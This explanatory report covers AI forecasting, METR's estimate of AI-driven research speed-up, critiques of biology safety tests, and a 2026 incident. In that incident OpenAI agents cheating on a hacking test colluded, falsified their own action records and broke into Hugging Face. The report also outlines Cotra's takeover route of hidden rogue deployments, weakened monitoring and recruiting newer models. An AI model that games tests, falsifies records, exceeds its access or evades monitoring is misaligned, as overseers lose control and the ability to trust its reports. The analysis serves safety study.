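In April, Cotra proposed three thresholds to replace the arbitrary 25% in her definition of automated research. A sector reaches adequacy when it could produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors still need people to run them. A sector reaches parity when AI alone would produce more than people alone. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only uses up the computer's time.

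She applied the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thought research was close to adequacy and might have reached it, though her best guess was that AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. Her median date for research parity was early 2030, with supremacy less than a year later. Her median for production parity was mid-2032. Redwood Research reports the two parity dates beside Greenblatt's, which were early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a slightly broader version of production that includes fighting wars.

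The best evidence on research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.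 The result also concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind on which Greenblatt found models furthest ahead.

Even a firm estimate that research had doubled its pace would not show that it had reached parity. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then people without AI would work at a pace of about 1.2. Parity requires AI without people to exceed that pace, but METR measured people and AI working together. Farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machinery, as Cotra pointed out, yet farm machinery can't farm alone. Similarly, AI could speed up research a lot even if the research would stop without people.

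But it matters a great deal for how soon parity might come. Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.) The day after the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. That is hard to reconcile with a median of early 2030 for research parity, unless the acceleration is doubtful to compound. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

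Cotra also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

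### Other people's forecasts

Cotra was too cautious about 2026, and so were most other forecasters. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd formally forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Cotra forecast about 80% five months after Todd, when the score was already about 40%.

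Cotra expected much faster progress in mathematical research than most AI researchers did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Cotra gave a 20% chance of a top-journal paper from AI within the year, which is a less demanding milestone, but she was right to expect faster progress. Her revenue forecast again looks too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion a year by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

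The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" did better than most. According to Todd, who draws on the group's own grading, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast overall, while Cotra's January forecasts were mostly too slow. The two are not quite comparable, because "AI 2027" describes the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median. The scenario was too slow in places. For example, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

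More than 400 people entered the survey of predictions for 2025. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their results placed 10th, 16th and 41st, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Like Cotra, the group's members revised their views towards faster progress early in 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, the group reported that spring.

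All of these comparisons concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, one reader pointed out that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a forecast that a model will be aligned.

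## Its posts on safety tests and the Hugging Face attack

Luca Righetti, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote two guest posts on safety tests. His main example was testing whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

### Tests hard enough to act on

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) argued that the tests of the time were too easy to show that a model was dangerous. A model that failed one was probably safe, but a model that passed might be safe too, because answering questions about biology is much easier than doing it. The UK's AI Safety Institute had found that leading models did as well on hard biology questions as PhD students who had an hour per question and internet access. Righetti thought even this result was too weak to justify pausing development or locking a model down, which would hurt the company and its users.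 Companies kept making the tests a little harder, but he worried that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on all of them and decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to act on.

He proposed working backwards from a result that would convince sceptics. His ideal test was a randomised trial in which non-experts tried to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and perhaps three months. He left open whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should trigger drastic measures. One reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. Another replied that this would be bad news, but that restricting AI would then do little to help.

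### What OpenAI's results could show

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024) examined the evidence on OpenAI's o1-preview model. OpenAI had rated the model's risk "medium", meaning it could help experts. A "high" rating was for models that could meaningfully help people with only basic training, and OpenAI had promised not to release such a model until safeguards brought the risk down. The company was developing a hands-on laboratory study but released o1-preview before finishing it, relying on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime. Righetti checked whether each test was clearly easier than coaching a novice in a laboratory and whether the model had clearly failed it, because a test could support OpenAI's conclusion only if both were true.

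On a test about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored 81% and experts with internet access scored about 79%, but OpenAI's report left out this comparison. On a test of practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, a near-final version of the model scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score. The model did clearly worse than experts only on a test about planning complicated experiments, where it scored 39.4% and they scored 60% using special software that it lacked. Four of the five results OpenAI reported for that test were exactly 39.4%, which made Righetti suspect a measurement error. The test has 41 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%, although an average over several attempts could.

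Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that perhaps OpenAI couldn't either. He also praised the company for publishing enough to let him check. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded two of the three tests. Cotra had handled the grant for at least one of them.

A reader who had built a similar test raised a more basic problem. Two models that scored 48% and 53% on the faulty-procedures test had scored 7% and 17% on his. A harder test would lower both scores, but it is less clear why it would widen the gap between them. The tests may not measure the same skill, or the skill their designers intended.

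OpenAI does not seem to have answered Righetti publicly, but its next report, the *o1 System Card*, published on 5 December 2024, addressed some of his criticisms. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions about procedures into open-ended ones and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them. Every model scored below the median scientist's 42%. The company also gave expert scores for the test of practical knowledge, where the o1 models beat the median expert but not the experts' consensus. By Righetti's standard, only the first result supports OpenAI's claim that its models could not replace laboratory skills. OpenAI kept the rating at "medium".

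Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the "high" level. A month later, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having "high" capability, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), so Righetti had been right about the timing.

### The trial he had asked for

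Righetti then helped run a smaller version of his ideal trial and was a senior author of the resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks, either with AI or with only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many completed all three core tasks, which surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had made predictions. The paper estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI having no effect or more than doubling the success rate.

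AI helped people much more with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The same problem may have held back people in the laboratory trial, where 40% never showed the AI a picture.

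Righetti, who had moved to METR, published the lessons he drew from the trial (METR, 2026). He wrote that models now beat experts on most biology tests, so companies can no longer use those tests alone to rule out danger. But the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. Giving each of the 153 novices the $50,000 in his original proposal would have cost about $7.7 million by itself. He suggested running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model that anyone can download and keep. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about those of late 2026.

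### Five wrong assumptions about the attack

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and many of those with impossible tasks tried to cheat.

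*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but they said the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Cotra's blog post, which gives only her personal views, lists five things she had been wrong about beforehand.

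About 1,200 agents had taken part in a shared message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of those joined the attack. She had expected a handful of agents. In less than a week, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board alone, and there were several other boards. She had read that agents left notes for each other, but had assumed that this was rare or a misunderstanding.

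Her third mistake was about the agents' purpose. Like most people, she thought they were after the answers. But within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and most joined the attack to learn more about the scorer. As Cotra explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so handing in the answers would have worked.

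The fourth surprise was how much the agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Cotra calls this altruism, but the sacrifice was small for many of them. Agents that had already seen an illegitimate answer believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and the others usually recruited agents with little budget left. One agent invented a type of experiment, agreed to a riskier version, and then backed out because it judged the benefit too small.

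Finally, she had not expected the agents to work so hard at falsifying records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. The investigators found only small cases, and saw no agent succeed in changing a record afterwards. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but people would have read the same records.

The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had misled them but were not confident they would have noticed. By tracing random messages back to their senders, they found that their first collection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. Their final collection covered well over 90% of the board's activity. The figures for scale are therefore fairly reliable,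 but the account of motives depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of other models' behavior.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra's most quoted claim comes from the first version of the post, where she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. A typical case then was one agent altering a test so that its program would pass. She expected very rapid progress over the next six months and was not sure there would be another warning shot, meaning an incident that reveals a danger while people can still act.

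She did not explain how a takeover would happen. One reader asked how and listed possibilities such as nanotechnology, extraordinary persuasion and a sudden robot coup, most of which seemed out of reach within six months. The reader had understandably taken the sentence as a forecast, because if AI had covered half the distance in six months, it would seem to need at most another six for the rest.

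On 30 August, Cotra added an explanation of how a takeover would happen. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes it at length. Agents would start inside the AI company by setting up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, they would gain control of the company and the systems it built. Once governments and armies depended on those systems, the agents could seize power by force. Her six-month forecast covers only the first step: she thinks leading agents will probably be *able* to set up a hidden deployment by about the end of February 2027. She calls the later steps plausible and gives no date for a takeover.

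The 50% is therefore an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability or a share of this route. If four later steps each had a 70% chance, the chance of all four happening would be only about 24%, so a takeover could be unlikely even if a hidden deployment were likely.

The agents would need a motive for the first step. They did seek resources for general use, such as better internet access, and Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would probably have launched more agents if they had found an easy way. But everything they did was for a test score, which is a very different motive from wanting to stay hidden for years. They also hardly considered humans. Cotra thinks this was an accident of what they had read, and that they might have planned just as hard to fool people if the paper describing the test had mentioned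 human reviewers. Rerunning the test with a different description could settle this, but OpenAI has withdrawn the main model and nobody is allowed to experiment on it.

There is better evidence that agents could get the access they would need. OpenAI reported that between 13 and 19 July, after the period Cotra studied, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. They acted conspicuously and the company soon shut them down, so the incident doesn't show that they could stay hidden. Cotra said that the difficulty of a hidden deployment depends on a company's security, which she lacks the expertise and inside view to judge fully, and that one might already be possible. Her forecast will be hard to score because a successful deployment would stay hidden.

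Recruiting newer models is less far-fetched than it sounds. The agents active on 19 July ran on a different model, yet they found the earlier agents' messages and built on their work. None of the 1,200 agents reported the others to a human, and only about half a dozen considered it. But no agent is known to have tried to secretly change how a company trains its next model, which is much harder than using another agent's notes.

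The first step of Cotra's argument is much stronger than the last steps, control of the company and then of armed force, which the incident does not support. Those last steps depend on how fast companies hand their work to AI. Cotra's median date for research parity was early 2030, so a deployment that started in February 2027 might have to avoid discovery for about three years. She accepts that more time gives people more chances to notice it, but doubts they would, because the intruders could use the time to hide better.

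### Readers and the press

Platformer corrected its earlier reports that the agents had wanted the answers, and used Cotra's explanation to argue for slowing AI development. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought a slowdown might hurt investors but that the current pace could be worse for everyone else. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also called the attack a warning shot and reported that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent another.

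Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, told Cotra he had been wrong to doubt that a conspiracy among AI agents could survive. He had doubted it because people can read the agents' reasoning and a single informer would expose the plot. He still thought superintelligence might be five to ten years away, but no longer found that very comforting. He had also published an essay describing the agents as "civilizations", and Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reported that critics accused him of treating software as people and so excusing the staff who had failed to contain it.

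Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar complaint in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She said that basic engineering could have prevented the incident, and that talk of machines with intentions suits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and the company blameless. She is probably right that proper isolation would have stopped this attack, but that does not explain why so many agents tried to cheat once they had the chance. Cotra, too, blames the company's choices, especially training that rewards hacking.

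In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport objected to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives. He thinks the models were more likely justifying their outputs afterwards with clichés from science fiction. His objection is a good reason to distrust words like "sacrifice", but it is less convincing about the cheating, because agents wrote that they would falsify a record and the record turned out to be false.

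In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, a column for the technology site Techdirt, Glyn Moody (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful way of making software sound human. But he approved of Cotra's account of what had surprised her, and admitted that it was hard to find other words for what the agents had done. He also described two other incidents that bear on her argument. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept harmful code, so such systems are not always indifferent to humans. The other incident, which became public in early September, involved OpenAI's agents using an old German wiki as a message board. The company had apparently known for months without disclosing it. Another warning had therefore arrived within two weeks of Cotra's post, but it was about events in May.
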